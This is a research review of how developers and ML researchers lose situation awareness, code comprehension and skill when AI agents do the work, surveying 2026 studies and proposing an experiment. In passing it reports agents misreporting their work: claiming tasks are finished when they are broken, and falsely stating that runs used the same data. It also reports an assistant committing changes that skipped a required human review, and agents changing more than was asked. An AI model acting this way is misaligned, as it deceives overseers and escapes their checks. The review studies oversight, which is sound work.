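Program comprehension is how well a person can infer what code does and why, for a given task. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) takes the core of this definition from an earlier one, "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code." The task matters because changing a learning rate requires much less understanding than changing how a program calculates the loss. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) defines the broader concept of project comprehension as a working understanding of how and why a system operates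 and how its parts relate.

Cognitive debt is the gap between how well a person or team understands a system and how well their work requires them to understand it. This follows the working definition in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 sources, most of them articles by software practitioners. Incomplete understanding does not count as debt if it is enough for the job or if a teammate knows the rest. Practitioners report that the debt builds up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass.

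The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey brought the term into wider use among programmers with a blog post in February 2026. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses it only for the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time. A later paper, *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), describes the result as a state in which no one can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do.

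Other people use the term "cognitive debt" differently. Oertel and colleagues apply it to one person doing one task, so a developer can have cognitive debt for code they produced with an AI model minutes earlier. They also describe a study of essay writing that used the term for reduced mental engagement among people using ChatGPT. Reduced engagement has little to do with whether a team can maintain its code, so a finding about one kind of cognitive debt is not automatically evidence about another.

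It is more useful to treat lost situation awareness as separate from cognitive debt, even though the broad definition could include it, since a researcher's work also requires knowing which runs are active. If every run and agent stopped, a researcher who had lost track of the experiment would be much better off, because the facts would stop changing and they could look them up one by one. Stopping everything would not help a team that cannot explain its training code.

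Storey's paper is closest to situation awareness where it discusses prediction. It covers predicting the effects of a code change, while projection means predicting where the current situation is heading. Someone might know that a run will fail at step 60,000 and still not know how to change its learning-rate schedule safely.

Skill is the ability to do the work oneself, such as writing a test or tracing a fault through unfamiliar code. In describing the out-of-the-loop problem, Endsley lists loss of skills separately from loss of situation awareness. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a report on a focus group of practitioners, also distinguishes losing a skill one used to have from cognitive debt, which means accepting, knowingly or gradually, that one does not fully understand parts of the system one is responsible for. People can slide into cognitive debt through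 what the report calls fly-by approval, where agents ask for confirmation so often that people click yes without thinking, as they do with cookie banners.

One loss can make another worse. Tavantzis and colleagues found practitioners who listed fading skills among the consequences of cognitive debt. According to one source in their review, supervising an AI model requires the same coding skills that overusing it may erode.

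### Four researchers

A researcher who returns to their training program after a week away might be able to explain every line of the version they wrote, but not know which runs are in progress or what the agents changed. They still have their comprehension and skill and lack only situation awareness, which they might regain in half an hour from an accurate list of runs, configurations and commits. The risk is that they rely on memory instead and assume that a default still has the value they gave it. If the agents have rewritten part of the program, the researcher has also lost some comprehension, without having forgotten anything.

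Conversely, a supervisor may know the progress and settings of every run but be unable to explain the loss function, the formula that the program uses to calculate the loss. This usually causes no trouble, because the supervisor can easily compare a loss curve with earlier ones. But if an agent changes the loss function and the loss drops below zero, the supervisor needs to understand the formula, since a negative loss is normal for some loss functions and can only mean a bug for others. The supervisor sees the negative number at once but can't tell whether it is normal or a bug, so poor comprehension of the code has caused a gap in situation awareness at Endsley's second level. The supervisor now has cognitive debt by the individual definition, because the task requires an explanation of the formula. The team has cognitive debt only if nobody else can explain it.

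An expert who has read all the records and understands the code, but has not debugged a run by hand for a year, might know roughly what is wrong and still spend an hour trying to remember how to reproduce the fault on a small example. Practice would speed this up much more than a fuller briefing. In the focus group, some practitioners said they kept certain tasks away from AI for fear of losing the skill, while others saw no reason to do work that a machine could do. The group partly agreed that programming skills are more at risk than system design skills.

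The last researcher has an agent's report that falsely states that all five learning-rate runs used the same data. This researcher understands the code, is in good practice, and could answer any question about the experiment without hesitation, but would be wrong about whether the runs used the same data. Unlike the returning author, who knows there is something to find out, this researcher has no reason to look. Endsley described a similar danger in cockpits, which she called "False Worlds." A flight computer draws the route the crew entered as a bright magenta line, so a programming mistake produces a clear picture of the wrong route. The crew could check it against a paper map, but that is slow, some names differ between the two, and people tend to ignore the map under time pressure.

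Confidence can also keep a team from noticing its cognitive debt. Storey cites Shaw and Nave's finding that people who accept AI output with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong, so a team may think it understands its system better than it does.

### How fast each loss arises and what repairs it

The four researchers need different kinds of help, and their problems developed at different speeds. The times in this table are rough estimates.

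| What is lost | How fast it can happen | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Within minutes, after one restart or commit | Checking runs, settings and changes against a reliable source |
| Program comprehension | Within minutes if an agent rewrites familiar code, or over months through forgetting | Reading the code, tracing what it does, and explaining or changing it |
| A team's shared understanding (cognitive debt) | Over weeks | Walkthroughs, joint reviews after failures, building a feature again |
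| Skill | Over months or years without practice | Doing the work by hand |

The estimate for cognitive debt comes partly from a student team that Storey taught. The team had been adding features quickly, but by the eighth week of the course simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey looked into it with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together, and cleaning up the code would not have given them those explanations. One class project is weak evidence for how fast the debt grows elsewhere, but Tavantzis and colleagues found the same misdiagnosis in practitioners' accounts.

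Researchers may be especially prone to losing track of experimental code. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) suggests that AI models could set off a spiral in research projects by producing more code while reducing people's understanding of it. Poorly understood code is harder to keep in order, and the resulting disorder makes it even harder to understand. The paper leaves testing this hypothesis to future work, but measurements of how well people understand code that AI wrote for them are relevant to the part about reduced understanding.

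For researchers, too, a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. A better dashboard won't help a supervisor who can't explain the loss function, and a two-hour code walkthrough is a slow way for the returning author to learn which jobs are running. When several losses occur together, it usually makes sense to restore situation awareness first. Otherwise, a researcher may spend an afternoon studying the training code, then learn that the failed run used last week's version and have to start again.

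## Why awareness fades while agents do the work

A researcher can lose track of an experiment overnight, without being careless, just because agents did the work. People build awareness of a task partly by acting on it, and agents now do much of the acting. Afterward, the researcher sees only a selection of what happened, often written by the agent that did the work. If these premises hold, awareness will fall unless researchers make an effort to learn in other ways what they used to learn by doing the work themselves.

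Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give the fullest recent statement of the argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026). They write that situation awareness decreases as people change from active participants into passive processors of information, which was also the most likely explanation in the navigation experiment. Their position paper uses other people's research and personal accounts to argue for changes in how companies build and use agents. It contains no new experiment, so the argument needs support from studies of how people work with agents.

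Mitchell and colleagues also make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI weakens the skills and judgment that supervision requires. People can lose awareness without losing skill, so the argument about awareness could hold even if the claim about skills is exaggerated.

### Learning about an experiment by running it

An agent restarted the augmentation baseline on four processors instead of eight. A researcher restarting the job by hand would have known about the change, because they would have had to find the free processors themselves. They might well have also stopped to think about the learning rate.

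Acting doesn't teach people everything, though. Someone who launched the baseline by hand could still have missed the default that flipped the images.

Most of the evidence on learning by acting concerns code rather than experiment runs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found that using agents left developers "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. One developer who wanted to change a font size first spent quite a while working out the code, because an agent had written it. Another compared reviewing such code to reading somebody else's handwriting.

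Developers seem to know that they understand less when an agent does the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% said they worked without one when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. In an experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found that students who used an agent understood their code less than students who wrote or adapted it themselves.

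Handing over work doesn't always reduce awareness, as the moving-boxes game showed. How much awareness a researcher loses probably depends on which jobs they hand over. They can learn a lot about an experiment from restarting a failed run, but very little from formatting a results table.

### From monitoring to waiting

OpenAI describes AI research as a labor-intensive process in which people design improvements, write evaluations and infrastructure, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and work successful ideas into a main training run. People learn something about the state of the research by doing each of these jobs, and agents have been taking on more of this work. But Fortune (2026) takes the spending figures to mean that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly.

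In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers, including four graduate students, work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the work. The researchers compared the diagrams with Sheridan's older account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: Plan, Teach, Monitor, Intervene and Learn. The researchers' version has seven: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

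In the Monitor stage, a developer reads the agent's reasoning, watches its commands and file changes, and checks intermediate results. In the Wait stage, which participants saw as distinct from monitoring, the developer does something else while the agent keeps working. One participant used the time to plan and hand out another round of work, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Developers could alternate between the two stages.

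An experiment changes while it runs, and a researcher who is waiting for the agent to finish doesn't learn about the changes. Waiting is still sensible, since there is little point in delegating work and then watching all of it. A researcher who starts a second agent in the meantime will come back to two sets of changes.

The cycle also ends differently. Sheridan's supervisors reflect on what happened and use the lessons in their next plan. In the corresponding stage for agents, Update Assets, developers write the lessons into files that the agent will read next time, so the developers no longer have to remember them.

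Participants in Park and colleagues' study saw Sheridan's stages before drawing their diagrams, which may have influenced the results. But Sheridan's stages don't include a Wait stage, so participants didn't copy it from him.

The team then analyzed 102 discussion threads, with 12,912 comments, from three Reddit forums for developers. At several stages, developers had to keep understanding the work agents had produced, which meant tracking what an agent was doing, what had changed, and how the code was evolving. The researchers chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so the threads show what people who discuss supervision find hard, not how common the difficulty is. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

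It is less clear how much people still monitor agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed rarely watched agents in real time, but these developers delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so they had little to watch. A year later, 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched agents' output and stepped in when needed, which could mean close attention or an occasional glance. Neither study covers jobs that run overnight while the researcher is asleep.

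### The agent's account of its own work

Nobody could read everything that a group of agents produces. Mitchell and colleagues list an agent's reasoning, tool choices, tool inputs, plans, exchanges with other components, and written content. This material arrives quickly, and some of it changes or disappears before anyone looks. Researchers who run their own experiments also look at only part of the output, but they choose which part. When an agent runs the experiments, they often start from its plan or summary.

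Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to its actions. One looked at the plan and the end result and did not care what the agent did in between. In the overnight example, a plan to test five learning rates on the same data would have matched what the researcher intended but would not have shown that the last two runs used different data.

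Some developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One had the agent run the tests and show the results, because the results were easier to review than the code. Another argued that if people could guarantee the quality of the tests, they could stop looking at the code. But tests only cover the cases that somebody thought of. After the interrupted change to the data split, separate tests of the training and evaluation programs could all have passed, because each program worked on its own and the error arose only when the two were used together.

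Other developers skimmed the agents' work. One checked that an agent's edits matched the reasons it gave for them, then read its closing summary. This would catch an agent whose actions contradicted its explanation, but not one that had misunderstood the task and acted consistently on that misunderstanding.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to systems that people can't fully follow, not as laziness. That seems fair, and it supports the premise, since most of the people interviewed were experienced developers who used agents several times a week. Agents have improved a lot since the interviews, so their plans and summaries may be more accurate now. But in the 2026 survey, 41% of developers still often saw agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

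Reading the code carefully doesn't fully solve this, because agents also do things that never appear in it. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, from accessing the internet to running destructive commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review. An agent can override a learning rate in its launch command without changing any code, so a researcher who reads every diff could still be wrong about the configuration.

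The selection might also get worse over time. Companies train models partly on people's approval, and a tired supervisor may approve whatever reads smoothly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training on such approvals could favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a potential feedback loop but don't measure it.

### Whether effort makes up the difference

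Researchers could accept all three premises and still avoid the conclusion by checking the agents' work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well that works. In its experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks provided. One program, for example, was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

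Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 65 attempts, they did more than run the required checks, so the failures were rarely due to a complete lack of checking. In 23 attempts, however, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize what it meant. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

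People who recognized the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Effort seems to help, but it has to go into a check that can expose the particular fault. To choose such a check, a researcher needs to know something about the experiment, and they would have learned some of that by doing the work themselves.

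Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that people must follow as it works. The experiment gives the objection some support, since participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. But participants with more experience of agents were no better at fixing defects, although those who knew Python better were. People may need to find out that they missed something before they improve, and they don't always learn this in ordinary work with agents.

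A visible failure may make people more alert only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task after the visible failure. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

Delegating work to an agent may not leave people with more attention for checking. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 11 participants while they programmed for 20 minutes with a chatbot and 20 minutes with an agent. A brain-wave measure of mental load was higher with the agent. Participants read the chatbot's code and asked how it worked, but with the agent they described what they wanted the program to do and checked whether the running program did it. The study was small and exploratory, and the measure is indirect. In a survey by Wu and colleagues,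 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

The survey also links demanding supervision to weaker understanding. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers tended to agree more strongly if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks (Spearman's ρ = 0.24) or to handle approval requests and other interruptions (ρ = 0.22). Squaring these rank correlations shows that each demand accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings of agreement.

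The other eight supervision activities, including tracking changes, showed no significant link. The result is also only a correlation, based on self-reported answers collected at one point in time. Difficult supervision may lead developers to approve code they don't understand, but approving such code may also make later supervision harder. Wu and colleagues leave the direction of causation to future studies.

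### The oversight inversion

People can also check an agent's work too late. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, October 2026) is an experience report that describes how Weber used an AI assistant to build an exam-grading program without writing any code by hand. It introduces the term "oversight inversion" for a change in how people come to see the code. With older autocomplete tools, a developer had to handle each change before it became part of the program, so she saw every one without extra effort. When an agent edits and commits by itself, she is no longer guaranteed to see the changes, so someone has to plan a check and make sure it happens.

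On the fifth day of the project, Weber introduced a rule that changes should go through a pull request, a proposal to merge new code that a person can examine first, but nothing enforced the rule yet. The same day, about fifteen screens of the program were showing wrong or empty results, and the assistant began repairing them. It proposed, edited and committed many changes in a single turn. Only five of the day's 39 code commits had the written specification that the process called for, and eight changes to the interface had no test.

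No single step seemed to break the rule. The problem was obvious in the commit record afterward, but by then the assistant had finished a series of changes that Weber was supposed to check along the way. She later made it impossible for the assistant to skip that check.

This is one developer's account of her own project, and it records which checks were missed but not what she knew at the time. It is still informative because they were missed even though checking was unusually easy for her. She was the program's developer, its user and an expert in its subject, so she didn't have to wait for anyone else's opinion.

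A researcher who reviews an agent's work at nine each morning could have the same problem. If the agent changes the data code at 2 a.m., it may finish the last two learning-rate runs, pick the best learning rate and start a longer run with it before the review. The researcher can still read the diff at nine, but they have to work out which results depend on the change and may have to repeat all three runs.

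### Planning before the agent starts

A detailed plan can give people much of the understanding they would otherwise get by doing the work. Park and colleagues found that some developers put most of their supervisory effort into planning. One said this gave them a very clear idea of how the features should work, what the architecture should look like and which technical decisions they had to make. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed some developers who drafted the data flow and main components with an agent, and one who wrote the crucial piece of code when the agent kept misunderstanding the task.

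This weakens the premise that people build awareness by acting, at least if acting means carrying out the work, because these developers learned a lot before anyone had carried out any of it. A researcher who has decided which five learning rates to test, on which data and for how long, also knows what the results ought to look like, so they can more easily notice when something is wrong.

But they can't learn from a plan what happened after the work started. In the same survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. A good plan can even make developers less likely to notice such problems. Developers in the Reddit threads said that well-structured plans let them stop monitoring and wait, in one case for days at a time.

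Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, saw attention fall in this way when they watched four software engineers use an agent to write a short script. All four concentrated during planning, and most reread the conversation to check the plan. Once the agent began writing and running code, their attention dropped, and two of them looked away from the screen. Afterward, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first one did. Being unable to explain the first function is more serious than forgetting the number of functions, which an engineer may have no reason to remember. Four people are too few to generalize from.

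### Reading and asking questions as the agent works

Some developers stay involved throughout. One in the Reddit threads liked to read the code and talk with the model while it worked, to understand what was happening. Another periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head." A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line, because coworkers made decisions in meetings that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked.

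This weakens the premise about selection. A developer who reads the code directly doesn't depend on the agent's summary, and one who asks questions at least decides what the agent should explain. The developer who rewrote functions by hand also took back some of the work from the agent. These developers may keep most of their awareness, though none of these studies tested what they knew. This is consistent with the argument's conclusion, which is only that awareness falls if nobody makes an effort to maintain it.

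The effort is hard to sustain as the work grows. In the survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. A researcher can follow one agent this way for an afternoon. With a dozen agents running overnight, most of the work is finished before the researcher can ask about it. The answers are again the agents' own accounts, which the researcher needs to check against the runs.

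## Experiments on how well people know code that AI wrote for them

Several research teams have had people write software with AI and then either questioned them about the code or had them work on it further without the AI's full help. These tests cover code but not experiment runs, so they measure program comprehension more than situation awareness.

### An agent against a chatbot

The experiment by Balepur and colleagues is one of the closest to real delegation, because its agent edited the files itself. They recruited 59 computer science students at two US colleges and dropped five who failed attention checks. The other 54 had 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn.

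Half the students, chosen at random, used an agent that proposed edits, which they could accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The rest used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves or adapt an example. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The experiment had no group that worked without AI.

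Agent users finished sooner and met more of the 15 requirements. Each student then answered up to 12 unannounced questions about their own code, seeing only the short snippets in the questions. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's *d* |
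|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What does this snippet do? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Agent users averaged about 67% across the four types of question, and chatbot users about 84%. The gap was largest on the question with paired snippets. The two snippets in each pair did the same thing in slightly different ways, so this question tested whether students recognized the code. Agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but someone can forget the wording of a program and still know how it works. The question about what a snippet does is better evidence that agent users understood the code less well.

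The two groups scored the same on questions about what a change to the program would do, which someone repairing it needs to know. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The second explanation seems more likely, since neither group got more than three quarters of the answers right.

In both groups, students with a stronger background in web programming understood their code better. But in the agent group, background made no difference to how well the first version of the game worked. A supervisor who saw only the finished games could not have told which agent users could explain theirs.

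Careful review may have helped. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who accepted changes by typing the next prompt. The careful reviewers also had stronger backgrounds, though, so their care may not explain their higher scores. Their average was still below that of the chatbot users.

Students knew that they understood somewhat less because they had used the agent, but they still wanted to use one. Even those who had used the chatbot rated an agent at 3.9 out of 5 for future tasks and the chatbot at 2.7.

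### Extending the code without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a new way to win, colored symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot this time. Students who had started with the agent did an estimated 3.8 percentage points better, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better. So the experiment did not show that either group was better at extending its code.

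Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out. Agent users started from a better game, but they knew its code less well. A path model, which is a set of linked regressions, divides the total difference between the possible routes:

17.7 (better starting code) − 20.4 (weaker comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8 points.

Controlling for initial accuracy means comparing students whose first games worked equally well. This comparison removes the 17.7 points and turns the small advantage into a deficit of about 14 points.

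This adjustment can mislead, because initial accuracy depends partly on the tool a student used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong programmers score 95% on the first task with either tool, while weak ones score 95% with the agent and 60% with the chatbot. Comparing everyone who scored 95% would match all the agent users with only the strong chatbot users. The agent users would then do worse on the next task even if the agent had not harmed their understanding.

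Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but students with equally good first games may still differ between the groups. The analysis adjusts for a 12-question background quiz, which should remove some of these differences but not those the quiz missed, such as persistence. Comprehension was not randomly assigned, so the 20.4 points could partly reflect other differences between students who understood their code and students who didn't.

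The reversal is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for why the agent users' head start disappeared. The unadjusted result is also relevant to someone deciding whether to use an agent, since better starting code is a real benefit. The adjusted result matters more once the code works and someone has to change it without the agent.

### Finding planted faults

In an emergency, being able to find out what is wrong with a function is more useful than knowing what it is for. Oertel and colleagues tested this with 35 people, from undergraduates to professional developers, using a crossover design, in which each person works under every condition and so serves as their own comparison.

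Each participant wrote one small Java program alone, wrote another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The three tasks were removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Across participants, each task was split among the three conditions as evenly as the number of people allowed. The programs had to pass a set of tests, and participants didn't yet know that their own understanding would be tested.

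The experimenter then planted four faults in each of the participants' two programs, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition, and the participants had to find them by reading. For the task they had only read about, they searched a ready-made program with five faults.

| Code | Faults found | Average time spent | Estimated seconds per fault (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 (27.0 to 39.3) |
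| Written with the chat model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 (34.4 to 50.1) |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 (72.2 to 105.2) |

When people searched for faults in code they had written alone, they finished about 20% faster. They also found a share of the faults that was 8.5 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 11%, which amounts to about one extra fault for every three programs.

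After accounting for the task, the order and participants' experience, Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 22% less time per fault in code they had written themselves. The size of this advantage is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%.

The difference between AI-assisted and unseen code is much clearer. People needed 52% less time per fault in code they had produced with the chat model than in unseen code (interval about 40% to 62%). Prompting a model, judging its answers and getting the program to pass its tests evidently teaches people a good deal about the code, so it would be wrong to treat all AI-written code as new to its user.

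The chat model also saved participants about ten minutes of writing time, and they later spent only 30 seconds longer looking for faults. They needed an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds to write a program with it and 24 minutes 41 seconds alone. That tradeoff is good for a program someone has to debug once, but it would be worse for training code that people return to for months, or if one of the missed faults spoiled a week of runs.

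Memory explains some of the difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. All the faults were changes to working programs, so someone who remembered the original could spot them without much reasoning. An agent's bug may have been in the code from the start, leaving no correct original to remember. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the value of having written the code. Participants also didn't have to find their own mistakes, which people easily overlook.

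Oertel and colleagues also measured how much of each participant's final program came from the model's answers and how much of their prompts was copied from the task description. Participants with higher shares of either found faults more slowly, and those with high shares of both were slower than the two separate effects would suggest. This analysis was exploratory, and participants chose how much to rely on the model, so less engaged or less capable participants may have relied on it more. Ten participants, one of whom described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done," admitted in interviews that they had checked the AI-written code only superficially.

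The tasks were tiny, with one method to write in each. The model, Qwen3-32B, was also weak by current standards. It is an open model from 2025, and Oertel and colleagues ran it with its reasoning mode turned off. In ten trial attempts at the grading task, it never produced a working program from the description alone, so participants had to help it. Five participants thought the mistakes they made while programming had shown them where to look for faults.

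Current agents would probably finish all three tasks without help, which would give people less reason to study the code. But Oertel and colleagues also say that a better model might write code closer to what developers expect, which could help people know it better. Their results can't show which effect would be larger.

### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a tool while AI helps them use it. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution.

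Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without using AI. The developers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*d* = 0.74, *p* = 0.01), and on average they had not worked significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The developers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to debug. A researcher whose agent fixes every crash misses the same practice.

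People could use the assistant and still learn. Four participants who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while two others who also asked questions about the code afterward averaged 86%. With so few people in each group, the gap may reflect differences between the people rather than how they used the assistant. The quiz also didn't cover the participants' own programs. Someone who knows Trio well could still have forgotten what their own code does, so the scores are evidence about learning a skill and only indirect evidence about how well people understood their own code.

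### Working in unfamiliar codebases

Researchers usually change existing programs instead of writing new ones. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of work by having 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar sports website of about 3,800 lines. The students added one feature without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then a similar one with it. They passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Their scores on questions about the codebase averaged 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.59).

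A sample of 15 could have missed a real difference in either direction, but the order of the tasks makes the result somewhat more worrying. By the time students used Copilot, they had already spent half an hour in the same codebase and answered questions about it, so their scores should have gone up. One student complained that Copilot supplied whole functions without explaining the changes, "which made me feel out of the loop." Students who understood the code better went back to look at it after writing or inserting something an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Looking back may have helped them understand the code, or they may have done it more often because they already knew what to look for.

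In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 participants changed an unfamiliar codebase. According to the summary by Oertel and colleagues, comprehension did not differ much with and without AI, except among participants who let the AI direct their work. Those participants did well only while they had the AI, and struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to a new task.

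*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) has the most realistic setting of these experiments. Ten experienced developers worked with an agent for up to two and a quarter hours on a golf application of about 67,000 lines. The agent was Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than those in the other experiments. After each task, the developers explained how the work had gone and how their solution worked. Three language models graded the explanations, checking those about the solution against the code the developer had submitted.

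Eight of the ten developers were above the group's median on both success and understanding, or on neither. Of the other two, one passed 112 of 136 tests, more than the average of any other group in the study, but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding and admitted to not really having looked at any files. The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

The four developers who did well on both measures spent 1.5% of their time reading code and about a quarter watching the agent work. They also often checked the running application themselves. So reading every line may not be the only way to stay informed. The study is too small to show that watching the agent caused the better understanding, and it had no group working without an agent, so it can't show how much using one reduced developers' understanding.

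### What the tests leave out

None of these six studies tested whether people knew the current state of an experiment, such as which runs were active, which settings a run was using or which results had become stale. There seems to be no published experiment that has tested this with researchers working with agents. Still, what the six studies did test resembles parts of Endsley's three levels.

| Study | What people had to know or do | Closest level |
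|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Recognize parts of their code, say what they do, predict the effect of a change | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Oertel and colleagues | Notice altered code and judge whether it is wrong | 1 and 2 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Explain how a library works and why code that uses it fails | 2 |
| Qiao and colleagues, *Faster but Not Wiser* | Explain existing code and predict what would happen without parts of it | 2 and 3 |
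| Alakmeh and colleagues | Understand an unfamiliar codebase | 2 |
| Qiao and colleagues, *Beyond the Prompt* | Recount the work with the agent and explain the solution | 1 and 2 |

These experiments match situation awareness only loosely, because code stays the same while someone answers questions about it. A student who predicts what would happen without a certain function is reasoning about a hypothetical change, while a researcher who predicts which job will fail by noon has to know what the jobs are doing now. The developers' accounts of working with the agent come closest to testing awareness of events, but the developers gave them after the work had stopped.

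People can know their code but not their runs, like the returning author, or their runs but not their code, like the supervisor who couldn't explain the loss function. Only an experiment that tests both kinds of knowledge could show how often people who have one also have the other.

### Freezing a task to test awareness

Endsley designed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the freeze-and-ask method used in the moving-boxes game, for situations that keep changing. During each freeze, the experimenters hide the screens and ask participants about the situation just before the freeze. The simulation then resumes where it stopped. Afterward, the experimenters compare the answers with the simulator's record.

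The questions have to come from an analysis of what the job requires. For example, it makes sense to ask a pilot for the aircraft's altitude but not for the color of a warning label. Experimenters usually score each question separately because a total score can hide an important weakness.

Hiding the screens prevents people from looking up the answers, and stopping at unpredictable times makes it harder for them to prepare. Asking partway through also avoids a problem with asking at the end, when people know how things turned out and may reshape their memories to fit.

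Stopping people to question them interrupts their work, and the questions may alert them to things they had been ignoring. The method also relies on memory. A researcher who doesn't remember a learning rate but can find it in five seconds may be aware enough for most purposes. To test for this, experimenters can show the screens again and time how long people take to find the answers they didn't know.

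### A possible study of agent-run experiments

The same method could work for machine-learning experiments. Suppose participants have six hours to find the best of five learning rates for a small language model, which is small enough that a run takes about half an hour. All of them have trained models before. The study assigns them at random to four groups:

- People in the manual group launch the runs and edit the code themselves, with a chatbot that can explain syntax but can't see their files.
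- People in the agent group give the task to an agent, which launches the runs, edits the code and reports back.
- Each person in the replay group follows a recording of someone from the manual group, with the same runs, code changes and notes, which the software presents as the work of an agent.
- People in the uninterrupted group use the agent but never face a freeze, so the experimenters can tell whether the questions themselves affect how people cope with the failure.

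The replay group would deal with a problem in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, where agent users ended up with better code than chatbot users. The manual and replay groups would have exactly the same experiments, so any difference in awareness between them would come from having done the work. Any difference between the replay and agent groups would come from the agent itself, perhaps because it works faster or writes less informative notes.

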